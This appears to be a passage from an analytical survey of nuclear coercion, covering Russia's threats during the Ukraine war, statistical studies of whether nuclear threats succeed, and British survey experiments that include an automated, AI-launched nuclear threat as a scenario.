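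Putin made his most direct threat on September 21, 2022, as Russia moved to annex several Ukrainian regions. He said Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territory, and that this was "not a bluff". In February 2024, after President Emmanuel Macron of France refused to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine, Putin spoke of a nuclear conflict and the destruction of civilisation.

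In 2023 Russia also moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, where they remained under Russian control. The next year it held exercises for tactical nuclear forces near Ukraine, and Belarusian troops joined for the first time.

In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack endangered "the very existence of the state". The new version lets Russia treat an attack by a non-nuclear country as a joint attack if a nuclear power supports it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, lists two further grounds for nuclear use: a conventional threat to the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, and reports of a massed launch of missiles or drones across Russia's border (cited in the Ukrainian article *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські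 удари*, 2026). Allison thinks Russia revised the doctrine mainly to discourage Western governments from building up Ukraine's missile stocks, since no government would want to bind itself in advance to a nuclear decision.

That same month Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried 36 inert metal darts instead of nuclear warheads, according to the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, 2025), and Russia notified Washington beforehand through a channel for reducing nuclear risks. Baev (*Escalation Management*, 2024) thought the strike had far more strategic than material effect. In December 2025 Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a likely Oreshnik base in Belarus. By September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief was saying that units of an Oreshnik brigade had arrived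 there (Murdoch, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow*, 2026).

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires the threatener to give up some control. Russia could have done this by taking warheads out of storage and pairing them with missiles, or by letting local commanders decide when to fire. Allison found no clear evidence that Russia delegated that authority, and he describes it as cautious about moving warheads. Russia's new deployments probably made its threats more visible without making an unintended war much more likely.

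Russia sent mixed nuclear signals in the autumn of 2026. On October 1 Putin warned that ever harsher retaliation leads to a "fatal point of no return", according to Reuters' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). In mid-November he joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. A week later Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike, according to Sanders's *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (2026).

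Within days the White House envoy Jared Kushner said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons", according to Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine* (2026). If Putin made this promise, he reduced some of the fear his threats had created. But he may also have won credit in the negotiations for not using weapons he had little reason to use.

### The scare of autumn 2022

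In the late summer of 2022 Ukrainian forces made large gains around Kharkiv and pressed the Russians at Kherson. Lissner and Warden, who both served in the Biden administration, recall in *Ukraine and the New Way of War* (2026) that a sudden collapse of the Russian lines then seemed possible, which would have opened the way to Crimea and might have threatened Putin's rule. They write that Putin's September threat and American intelligence together led Washington to treat nuclear use as a real possibility. In October President Biden said the world had not "faced the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis (quoted in Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, *Deter and Divide*, 2023).

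In September 2024, Burns recalled "a genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, but added that the CIA had never thought the United States should be "unnecessarily intimidated", according to CNBC. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the likelihood of nuclear use a "coin flip". Yet the Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* records that American agencies continually watched Russia's nuclear forces and repeatedly found no sign of imminent use.

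These statements are compatible if the officials were describing what might happen after a collapse. Lissner and Warden report Burns's warning as conditional on a collapse. If Sullivan meant the same, and a collapse had a one in ten chance, the overall risk of nuclear use was about 5 percent. That would still be extremely high, but far lower than an even chance of nuclear use that autumn.

The United States answered with threats of its own. Officials warned publicly of "catastrophic" consequences, and Sullivan spoke privately with two of Putin's senior advisers. On November 14 Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to deliver the warning. The administration also encouraged China and India to advise Russia not to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Poland's foreign minister claimed that the Americans had threatened to destroy all Russian positions in Ukraine with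 conventional weapons if Russia set off even one nuclear device.

Russia used no nuclear weapons, but this does not show that the warnings worked, because the collapse never happened. Putin said in 2024 that he had not considered using tactical weapons during the retreats of 2022, but he would have had reason to say this even if it were false. Russia abandoned the city of Kherson within weeks of declaring the region its own, so losing annexed territory was not enough to trigger a nuclear response, at least when the army could withdraw in good order.

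### Keeping NATO forces out

NATO has not fought in Ukraine, and Lavikainen, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, considers Russian nuclear blackmail the main reason. CNA (2025) also credits Russia with deterring direct intervention. Biden, who often spoke of avoiding a third world war, refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine because he thought the risk of combat between NATO and Russian pilots was too great.

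Biden said in December 2021 that sending American troops to Ukraine was "not on the table", two months before Putin's warning on the day of the invasion. The warning therefore cannot have caused Biden's decision, although Russia's nuclear arsenal may have. The United States also had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and had sent no troops when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so it might have stayed out even if the invader had been a large power without nuclear weapons.

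Macron's February 2024 proposal on ground troops is a second case in which the order of events can be checked. Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany had ruled out sending troops by February 27, two days before reports of Putin's nuclear warning. Britain, Poland and NATO's secretary-general also said they had no such plans, and within weeks Putin softened his language. The allies' fear of a wider war probably mattered, but most of it did not depend on that threat. Russia's arsenal seems to have been the main deterrent, and the threats perhaps reminded Western leaders of a danger they already took seriously.

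### Slowing and limiting Western arms

Russia had less success in stopping weapons deliveries. Western governments eventually supplied almost all the weapons they had at first withheld and removed most of the limits on their use.

| Western decision | Date | Time since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany and the United States agree to send tanks | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Britain sends Storm Shadow cruise missiles | May 2023 | 15 months |
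| Washington approves training on F-16 fighters | May 2023 | 15 months |
| Washington accepts strikes on Crimea with longer-range ATACMS missiles | Early 2024 | About 2 years |
| Washington allows strikes just inside Russia with American weapons | Mid-2024 | About 27 months |
| Washington allows strikes deeper inside Russia with ATACMS | Late 2024 | About 33 months |
| Western allies say they have lifted all remaining range limits | May 2025 | 39 months |

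Delays in sending Western weapons to Ukraine are the best evidence that Russia's threats had some effect. In 2022 Biden repeatedly refused to send rockets that could strike into Russia, and officials choosing which weapons to send asked how Russia would respond. Chatham House's *Russian nuclear intimidation* goes further, arguing that fear of escalation made Western governments unwilling to give Ukraine what it needed to win, and that their reluctance taught Russia that even implausible nuclear threats work.

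Lissner and Warden attribute most decisions about aid to limited money from Congress, short American stocks, and officials' view that artillery shells and air defences would be more useful than expensive missiles, rather than to fear of escalation. As former members of the administration, they have an interest in saying so. But they admit that fear of escalation delayed ATACMS, restricted strikes inside Russia and limited cooperation with Ukrainian forces on the ground, and that Washington held some aid back longer than it needed to. This admission is more persuasive than their general claim because it is less flattering to them.

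Washington lifted its limits mostly in response to what Russia did on the battlefield. It allowed strikes across the border after Russia stepped up attacks on the Kharkiv region from its own territory, and longer-range strikes after North Korean troops joined the war. Before the second decision, Putin had warned in September 2024 that such strikes would put NATO "at war with Russia", and had announced the coming changes to the nuclear doctrine. This was the most specific threat of that year, but it did not stop Washington from allowing the strikes. Russia responded with the Oreshnik strike, which hit only Ukraine.

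### Arms in small steps

Stein calls the American approach "learning by doing". Washington would supply one new system, wait to see how Russia reacted, and then consider the next. Anonymous officials said they asked after each step that brought no retaliation, "can we do the next thing?" These are the salami tactics that Schelling described, used to get around a nuclear threat. Allison quotes the Russian analyst Sergei Markov, who thought the Americans had decided to cut Russia's red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads".

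The fact that Western governments sent weapons to Ukraine gradually does not prove that officials were managing risk, since a government short of weapons would have done the same. But the officials' own statements suggest that managing risk was part of the purpose. Lissner and Warden believe that Russia might have attacked NATO directly if the United States had helped Ukraine strike deep into Russia in the first days of the war, though nobody can check this because no Western government tried it.

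Small steps are safer when the other side reacts mildly before it reacts violently, because the side taking them can then stop in time. Their size alone does not make them safer, since ten steps that each carry a 1 percent chance of war carry a combined risk of about 9.6 percent. Stein warns that officials may learn too much from their successes and then cross a threshold they could not see. Moving slowly also hurt Ukraine, which could have used ATACMS earlier against airfields and supply hubs to support its offensives in 2023 and 2024.

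### Making Ukraine give ground

Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine give up any territory. Ukraine took back Kherson in November 2022, weeks after Putin had promised to defend the annexed regions by every means. In August 2024 it invaded Russia's Kursk region and occupied as much as 530 square miles. In June 2025 its drones destroyed strategic bombers that were part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. Russia holds Ukrainian land because its army seized and kept it, which is brute force in Schelling's sense.

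The threats may still have restrained Ukraine through its suppliers, much as Pakistan had tried to worry Washington into restraining India. Early in 2023 American officials implied that a major campaign to take Crimea would be too dangerous, and their fear of such a campaign contributed to the delay in supplying ATACMS missiles. In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised not to use his partners' weapons outside occupied Ukrainian territory, because he needed those partners to keep supplying Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia made its threats of November 2026 to get Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes inside Russia.

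Ukraine refused to yield because it was fighting for its existence and would accept a great deal of risk. It also had little reason to believe that concessions would make it safe. In 1994 Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to threaten or use force against it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* notes that Moscow disregarded those commitments in 2014 and again in 2022.

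### Whether the threats wore out

CSIS's *The Long Shadow*, which draws on nearly 450 Russian statements and actions, found that officials in Moscow stepped up their threats after battlefield setbacks, so Western governments saw many warnings followed by no nuclear action. After Ukraine invaded Kursk, Zelensky said that the "illusory concept of so-called red lines" had crumbled. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* dates the collapse of Russia's strategy to late 2025, after displays of new weapons such as the Burevestnik missile had exposed the gap between propaganda and capability. The article also points to changes in American policy under Trump, so the repetition of unfulfilled threats was not the only cause.

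The new doctrine has had a similar problem. Medvedev wrote in November 2026 that it gave Russia the right, and sometimes the duty, to use nuclear weapons. But he also said that Russia had not yet seen a "direct need" to do so, even though its enemies had already created situations that met the doctrine's conditions. He thereby admitted that these conditions do not commit Russia to using nuclear weapons when they are met.

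Such threats can lose force quickly. Suppose an official initially thinks it equally likely that Russia is bluffing or that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 10 percent chance of serious retaliation. After ten such deliveries without retaliation, he should put the chance that the second view is right at about 26 percent. This assumes that the next step resembles the last ten. Deliveries of tanks and missiles would reveal little about what Putin would do if his army were collapsing, which was the danger American officials feared most in 2022.

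The theory of shared risk can explain why the threats failed to stop arms deliveries, since Russia gave up little control over its weapons. It is less obvious why the threats still slowed deliveries for more than two years. Much of the fear probably came from the war itself, which could have led to a clash that neither side intended. Medvedev appealed to this fear in 2024 when he said that nobody could rule out the "accidental, unintentional start of a nuclear conflict". Washington was particularly alarmed that May, when Ukrainian drones hit two radar stations that help warn Russia of a missile attack. Russian leaders could have taken the strikes as an attempt to blind their nuclear forces.

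### Russia and NATO territory

Western weapons reached Ukraine through Poland and Romania, so Russia had a strong military reason to attack depots and railways in those countries. Biden warned that the United States would defend "every inch" of NATO territory, and Russia has not openly attacked it. In May 2024 Moscow claimed a right to strike British military targets outside Ukraine if Ukraine used British weapons inside Russia. Ukraine later fired Western missiles into Russia, but Russia did not carry out the threat. It limited itself to jamming Western satellites, sending aircraft into NATO airspace and sabotaging infrastructure in Europe.

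This is reasonably good evidence that NATO deterred Russia, but the nuclear guarantee may not have been the main reason. NATO's conventional forces were stronger than Russia's, and most of the Russian army was busy in Ukraine. Russia could have wanted to avoid a second war even if NATO had no nuclear weapons. Both sides followed what the political scientist Alexander George called a "basic rule of prudence" between the Cold War superpowers, that neither should start military action against the other's forces. Within that limit, they were on opposite sides of a huge conventional war, as one would expect from the stability-instability paradox.

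The rule does not prevent Ukraine from acting where NATO and Russian forces are close together. On November 21, 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland, and the ship drifted into Finnish waters. Five days later, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe accused NATO countries of taking part in such attacks and said the world was "inching closer" to nuclear war (Lemon, 2026, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO*).

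## What statistical studies find about nuclear threats and bargaining success

The records of the Cuban missile crisis or the war in Ukraine can show only how particular governments responded to nuclear danger. To find out whether nuclear weapons usually help a state get what it demands, political scientists compare the outcomes of many disputes. Two such studies appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* in early 2013. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with nuclear weapons are no better at coercion than states without them. Matthew Kroenig found that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the side with more of them tends to win. All three later expanded their arguments into books, and scholars still disagree about how far the findings conflict.

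### Threats by states that have nuclear weapons

Sechser and Fuhrmann present their main test in *Standoffs*, a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They use Sechser's catalogue of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In each case a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force, in words or by actions such as troop movements. Because several states sometimes made a threat together, the study compares 242 pairs of challenger and target. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

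Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in ten of about fifty cases, or 20 percent, compared with 32 percent for challengers without nuclear weapons. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases.

These raw figures could mislead if nuclear states tend to make threats in harder circumstances. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore adjusted for conventional power, past conflict between the two states, the stakes and the challenger's military preparations. The estimated chance of success was then 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, a difference that is not statistically significant. They also tried counting warheads, comparing the two arsenals in several ways, and treating a threat as successful even if compliance was partial or involved a small amount of fighting. None of these changes produced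 an advantage for nuclear states.

Their explanation is that most compellent threats concern things for which nuclear weapons are of little use. A state cannot use a nuclear weapon to free hostages or take a city intact, and a great power can usually rely on its conventional forces instead. Using nuclear weapons would also bring sanctions and hostile alliances, even if the target could not retaliate. The challenger's survival is rarely at stake, so the target has good reason to doubt that the challenger would accept these consequences. American threats failed to make North Korea release the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, although neither country would have lost much by complying.

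Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020) debated the book with Sechser and Fuhrmann in *Roundtable XI-15*. Kyle Beardsley objected that standard statistical tests are poorly suited to proving that something has no effect, so failing to find an advantage doesn't show that none exists. If the cases were independent and comparable, the raw numbers would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from about 25 percentage points worse for nuclear challengers to about 1 point better. A large advantage would be hard to reconcile with that range, but this conclusion depends heavily on whether the cases really are comparable.

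Beardsley argued that states that have struggled to coerce others may be more likely to build nuclear weapons, in which case their poor record would reflect the kind of state they are, not the effect of the weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that states have mostly sought the bomb because they feared nuclear blackmail. Mao Zedong, for example, started China's programme mainly because of American nuclear threats in the early 1950s. Sechser and Fuhrmann agreed, however, that the question needs more research.

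### Shows of force and explicit threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested whether nuclear states manipulate risk. They reasoned that if brinkmanship works, nuclear-armed challengers should escalate more often. Nuclear challengers made some show of military force in 78 percent of cases, and non-nuclear challengers did so in 74 percent. The rate was 75 percent whether or not the challenger had a nuclear monopoly over its target. Adjusting for other factors did not change the result, even though they took the adjustments from a study that had found the opposite.

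This finding is better evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons make states reckless than against Schelling's theory. The measure records whether a challenger made a show of force, but not how much nuclear danger it created. The same naval exercise is far more dangerous between two nuclear powers than between two states without nuclear weapons, so equal rates of escalation can carry very different risks.

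Cases of open nuclear danger are more relevant, and Sechser and Fuhrmann examine nineteen of them. They classify nine as failures and ten as apparent successes, but argue that few of the ten were real successes. They accept that nuclear threats probably helped in the Cuban missile crisis and in the Soviet Union's border conflict with China in 1969, though they call the Soviet success "feeble". They also find that leaders often missed or misread the signals.

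In "Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality", the last chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann state that "nuclear blackmail does not work". In a roundtable on the book, Dan Reiter said he thought their evidence supported a weaker claim. He compared nuclear coercion to a fire axe kept behind glass, useful only in rare and dire circumstances. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that nuclear coercion is more likely to work under three conditions: the challenger has weak conventional forces, its survival or something close to it is at stake, and it expects little international backlash. They thought a Pakistani nuclear threat would be credible if Indian troops were marching on Islamabad. Such a threat would mostly be an attempt to survive, so it tells us little about whether a state can use nuclear threats to gain something new.

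Reiter also called the record very limited, because governments have made few open nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann disagreed, pointing out that besides the compellent threats, their book covers more than 300 military confrontations over territory and about 1,500 rounds of territorial negotiations. They added that no theory they knew of requires a nuclear threat to be explicit. But these additional cases only help show whether possessing nuclear weapons gives a state an advantage, and the evidence on whether threatening to use them works is still limited to nineteen cases.

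### The case for superiority

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, adds arsenal size to brinkmanship theory. A state with nuclear superiority expects to suffer less than its opponent in a nuclear war, so it should accept a higher risk of one, hold out longer and win more often.

Powell's formula for resolve shows how this could work. Suppose two states each gain 10 by prevailing and lose 10 by submitting, but one would lose 190 in a nuclear war and the other 390. Their resolve is then 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The dispute would have to matter about twice as much to the weaker state for its resolve to match its opponent's.

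Kroenig studied 20 crises from the International Crisis Behavior database in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. A state won if it achieved its basic goals. The side with more nuclear warheads won in 14 of 26 pairs (54 percent), and the side with fewer won in 4 of 26 (15 percent). The gap is large, but several pairs come from the same crisis, so they are not 26 independent tests.

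Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly criticize studies like this for using a database in which about 85 percent of the observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft and rescued hundreds of hostages from rebels, while the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, so the case counts as one nuclear power beating another, even though the United States demanded nothing from the Soviet Union and received no concession.

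Scholars who share Kroenig's view reply that nuclear weapons influence every crisis involving a nuclear power, even when no one mentions them. This assumption is reasonable when one nuclear power wants something from another. But it does not make the Congo case support their view, because American superiority could hardly have made Moscow back down from a position it had not taken.

The dispute has influenced policy. Kroenig's book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) openly defends superiority, and he sat on the congressional commission that in 2023 called for an American nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject both the theory and the policy. They argue that Kroenig and others treat unique crises as interchangeable data points, overlook concessions by the stronger side,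 and confuse the forces a state needs for deterrence with those it would need for compellence. Their first point would also count against Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics, and against any general lesson Preble and Ruiz draw from their own cases. But it has more force against Kroenig, because with only 20 crises a few questionable judgments could change the result.

### Ten nuclear threats

In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a working paper from January 2024, Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser say they think neither side has tested nuclear threats properly. They count only cases in which a nuclear-armed state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, explicitly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. They found such threats in 17 percent of Kroenig's cases and 12 percent of the nuclear challenges that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied. They found ten such threats since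 1945.

| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Target's nuclear arsenal | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | None | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Small (Britain only) | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Large (United States) | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Large (United States) | No |
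| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Withdraw missiles from Cuba | Much smaller than the challenger's | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Small and new | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Small and new | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Large (Soviet Union) | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | None | No |
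| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for militants and hand over suspects | Small | No |

The success rate is 30 percent, but with only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The rate also depends on judgments about why the targets complied. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the British and French withdrawal from Suez as a Soviet success, while Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because they think other reasons were far more important. The ten cases also include the United States' threat of further attacks on Japan, made after it had already destroyed Hiroshima. Without that case, two of nine threats succeeded.

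Downes and Glaser distinguish two ways a nuclear threat can arise. Most threats follow a crisis that has been escalating for some time. Each government already knew roughly how strong the other was and how much it cared about the dispute, and either could have given way earlier. Governments that have not given way are therefore likely to be well matched, so knowing which has more weapons or larger interests no longer helps predict the winner. The outcome depends on what each side does next to show its determination. This argument builds on James Fearon's work in the 1990s.

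A nuclear threat can also come as a surprise. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb. Khrushchev hoped to finish installing his missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed, so he gave little weight to the risk of a nuclear confrontation when he decided to send them. In such cases the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account, so a challenger with a large advantage should be more likely to succeed.

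The theory explains why a good predictor of who enters a crisis may be a poor predictor of who wins it, but the cases are a weak test of the theory. One of the three purely surprise threats succeeded, as did one of the six that grew out of an escalating crisis. Cuba has features of both types. Downes and Glaser acknowledge that only one case followed a long path of escalation by both sides.

### Concessions before anyone makes a threat

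Selection effects can also distort the figures. If a target gives way as soon as it sees that a nuclear-armed neighbour wants something, as the clearly less resolute side does in Powell's auction model, the neighbour makes no threat, so databases record no success.

Suppose 100 states face a demand from a non-nuclear challenger, and another 100 face a similar demand from a nuclear one. No state in the first group gives way before being threatened. In the second group, 40 give way at once, and most of the other 60 are determined to resist.

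| | Non-nuclear challenger | Nuclear challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that give way before any threat | 0 | 40 |
| Threats made | 100 | 60 |
| Threats that succeed | 32 | 12 |
| Recorded success rate | 32% | 20% |
| Disputes the challenger wins | 32 | 52 |

The recorded success rates in this example match those that Sechser and Fuhrmann found, but the nuclear challenger gets its way far more often. Even a much smaller number of unrecorded concessions would close the gap. If only 15 of the 100 targets facing a nuclear challenger gave way before any threat, and 20 percent of the remaining 85 yielded to one, the two kinds of challenger would do equally well.

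Selection can also raise the recorded success rate, because challengers may avoid threats they expect to fail. If the nuclear challenger in the example did not threaten 30 targets that would certainly have refused, 12 of its remaining 30 threats would succeed. Its recorded success rate would double to 40 percent, although it would have won no more disputes.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for selection in several ways. They checked whether nuclear states demand more, and found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. Nuclear challengers had no consistent advantage whether the stakes were high or low. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat and its chance of success gave the same result. They also looked at disputes that were already under way when one side acquired nuclear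 weapons, since any later concession would be visible. They acknowledged that no single test was conclusive, but thought the tests together weakened the other explanations.

Downes and Glaser doubt that hidden concessions, made before any threat is issued, have been common. They argue that a target has little reason to give way in advance, because the threat may never come, and the target can usually still concede if it does. Few governments would expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, and a concession on a major one would be easy to see. Downes and Glaser know of no example. Other scholars have argued that merely acquiring nuclear weapons can win concessions, but three of their four cases involve concessions from allies. In the fourth, Washington recognized Communist China, but it had other motives for doing so, such as isolating the Soviet Union.

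These arguments make it unlikely that historians have missed many large surrenders to nuclear blackmail. They are less convincing for small concessions, such as a government's decision not to press a claim against a nuclear-armed neighbour, because a government that holds back out of fear may leave no record of its reason.

### When arsenals are unequal

Selection may also explain why Kroenig's finding holds for only some crises. Earlier studies usually recorded only which side had more weapons. As Lauren Sukin explains for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), this treats a lead of a few warheads like an overwhelming one. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) separated crises between states with similar arsenals from those in which one side was vastly stronger. Superiority was associated with victory when the arsenals were similar, but gave no advantage when they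 were very unequal.

Fanlo and Sukin reason that a state facing annihilation will normally give in before a crisis starts. It will resist only if giving in would also threaten its existence, and it will then accept a great deal of risk. The stronger side, which usually has less at stake, backs away. North Korea's position against the United States is an obvious example. The argument also implies that superiority might have won concessions before a crisis began, when weaker states decided not to resist. But their study uses the same crisis data as Kroenig's, so most of its cases also lack a nuclear threat.

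If nuclear superiority takes effect before a crisis begins, it should discourage opponents from starting one. Suh (2023) tested this in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, using new data on strategic nuclear forces. A state with a superior arsenal was no less likely to face a crisis started by a nuclear-armed opponent, and the result held for several measures of the balance. This fits poorly with Kroenig's argument, because governments can see the nuclear balance when they decide whether to start a crisis. However, Suh tested whether superiority deters challenges, and weaker states might still give in to a stronger state's demands without a crisis.

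Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that statistical studies of crises, disputes and threats have produced conflicting results. Part of the reason may be that warhead counts leave out other parts of a state's nuclear capability and don't measure how leaders see the nuclear balance. Using archives and interviews from both superpowers, Logan found that leaders understood the balance in inconsistent and subjective ways. Kennedy's reply to General LeMay in 1962 suggests that having more warheads will not embolden a president who thinks only of the cities he would lose.

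Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, models a situation in which a better arsenal might let a state escape nuclear stalemate. In the model, the better arsenal clearly makes the state safer only in narrow circumstances. When it increases the advantage of striking first, it may get the state better peace terms, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

### Opponents that can retaliate

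Most of these statistics concern targets that could not have struck back with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann list roughly fifty threats by nuclear states, only seven of them against a nuclear-armed target. Three of the seven succeeded: the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez in 1956, and American threats to the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962 and over a submarine base there in 1970. That is a success rate of 43 percent, compared with 16 percent against targets without nuclear weapons.

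Seven cases are too few to show that nuclear threats work better against nuclear powers, since the 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from about 10 to 82 percent. There is even less evidence about threats under mutual assured destruction. By 1970 the Soviet Union had a force that the United States could not expect to destroy, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear threat, even an implied one, in the submarine base dispute. The low overall success rate in their book therefore provides very little evidence about coercion between states that both have a secure second-strike capability.

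In 2009, Beardsley and Victor Asal studied how crisis outcomes change when the target has nuclear weapons, using 79 pairs of states from 36 crises. They found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, but that its advantage shrank or disappeared if the opponent also had nuclear weapons. The crises in Kroenig's study and in Fanlo and Sukin's all involve nuclear powers on both sides, which makes them more relevant here despite the doubts about the data. Superiority may still matter when a nuclear-armed target isn't sure its weapons would survive an attack, because a first strike could greatly reduce the damage from retaliation.

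The advantage should fade once both arsenals are secure. Downes and Glaser argue that if each side can destroy everything the other values, extra warheads add nothing of importance. Suppose nuclear war means a loss of 1,990 for one side and 2,190 for the other, while the gain from prevailing and the loss from submitting stay the same as before. Their resolve is then 1 percent and 0.91 percent, respectively. The weaker side would match its opponent if it cared 10 percent more about the dispute, a difference too small for either government to detect. Relative interests should then decide the outcome, but neither side would risk nuclear war at all unless its interests were very large.

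In Downes and Glaser's list, the Soviet threats over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 and Nixon's alert in October 1969 targeted a state that the challenger could not have disarmed. All three failed. The two successes against nuclear-armed targets came in 1962 and August 1969, when the target's force was much weaker than the challenger's. This fits the idea that a secure second strike protects a state from nuclear compellence, although Nixon's alert was so obscure that it would probably have failed against anyone.

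A count of compellent threats also leaves out part of what happened over Berlin. It records Khrushchev's demand as two failures of nuclear coercion, but excludes the American threat to use nuclear weapons if he took the city, because that threat was deterrent. The American threat may have helped to make him give up. Trager and colleagues disagreed about how far scepticism should extend to deterrence. Nina Tannenwald pointed out that Egypt and Syria attacked a nuclear-armed Israel in 1973, and thought that the same serious disadvantages of using nuclear weapons weakened deterrent threats against non-nuclear states. Sechser and Fuhrmann accepted that their theory might apply there too, but they had tested it only on compellence.

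## What experiments and simulated crises show

Statistics on past disputes can't easily separate the effect of a nuclear threat from the effect of the circumstances in which states make one. An experimenter can do so by deciding at random who faces which threat. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in politics, temperament and everything else, so a large difference in their responses must come from the threat. The experimenter also sees how everyone responds, including people who in real life would have given way before anyone threatened them.

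The main thing missing from an experiment is danger. Nobody who answers a survey about nuclear war expects to die from a bad choice. Even physical danger may not seem real in an experiment. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), people faced a real self-driving vehicle under controlled conditions, and their behaviour implied that avoiding a crash mattered fairly little to them. They may have trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle in time.

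### Three threats over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested nuclear threats in three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the country's east, and Vladimir Putin, still in power, has now invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to defend. All participants first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, and adds only that Russia could detect such an attack.

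They then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. For a randomly chosen half of each public sample, the threat was also automated, so artificial intelligence would launch the weapon once Russia's warning systems detected the attack. The MPs read both the automated and non-automated versions, in random order. In every explicit version, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

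Survey participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, as a measure of credibility. They also said whether they would support or oppose Britain joining its allies in crossing it, as a measure of willingness to yield.

In the first experiment, making the threat explicit rather than ambiguous raised the share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35 to 56 percent, and lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent. When a computer would launch the weapon, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was about 12 percentage points higher than when Putin would decide, and 20 percent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line, up from 10.9 percent.

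The wording may explain part of this difference, because the automated version stated that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second experiment left that sentence out, since a real system might well have an override. The automated threat was still more credible than the other explicit threat, but it no longer made people significantly more willing to yield.

The MPs, who read the second experiment's wording, reacted less strongly. The table shows their average answers. A higher number in the second row means more opposition to crossing the line.

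| MPs' average answer | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat | Explicit and automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

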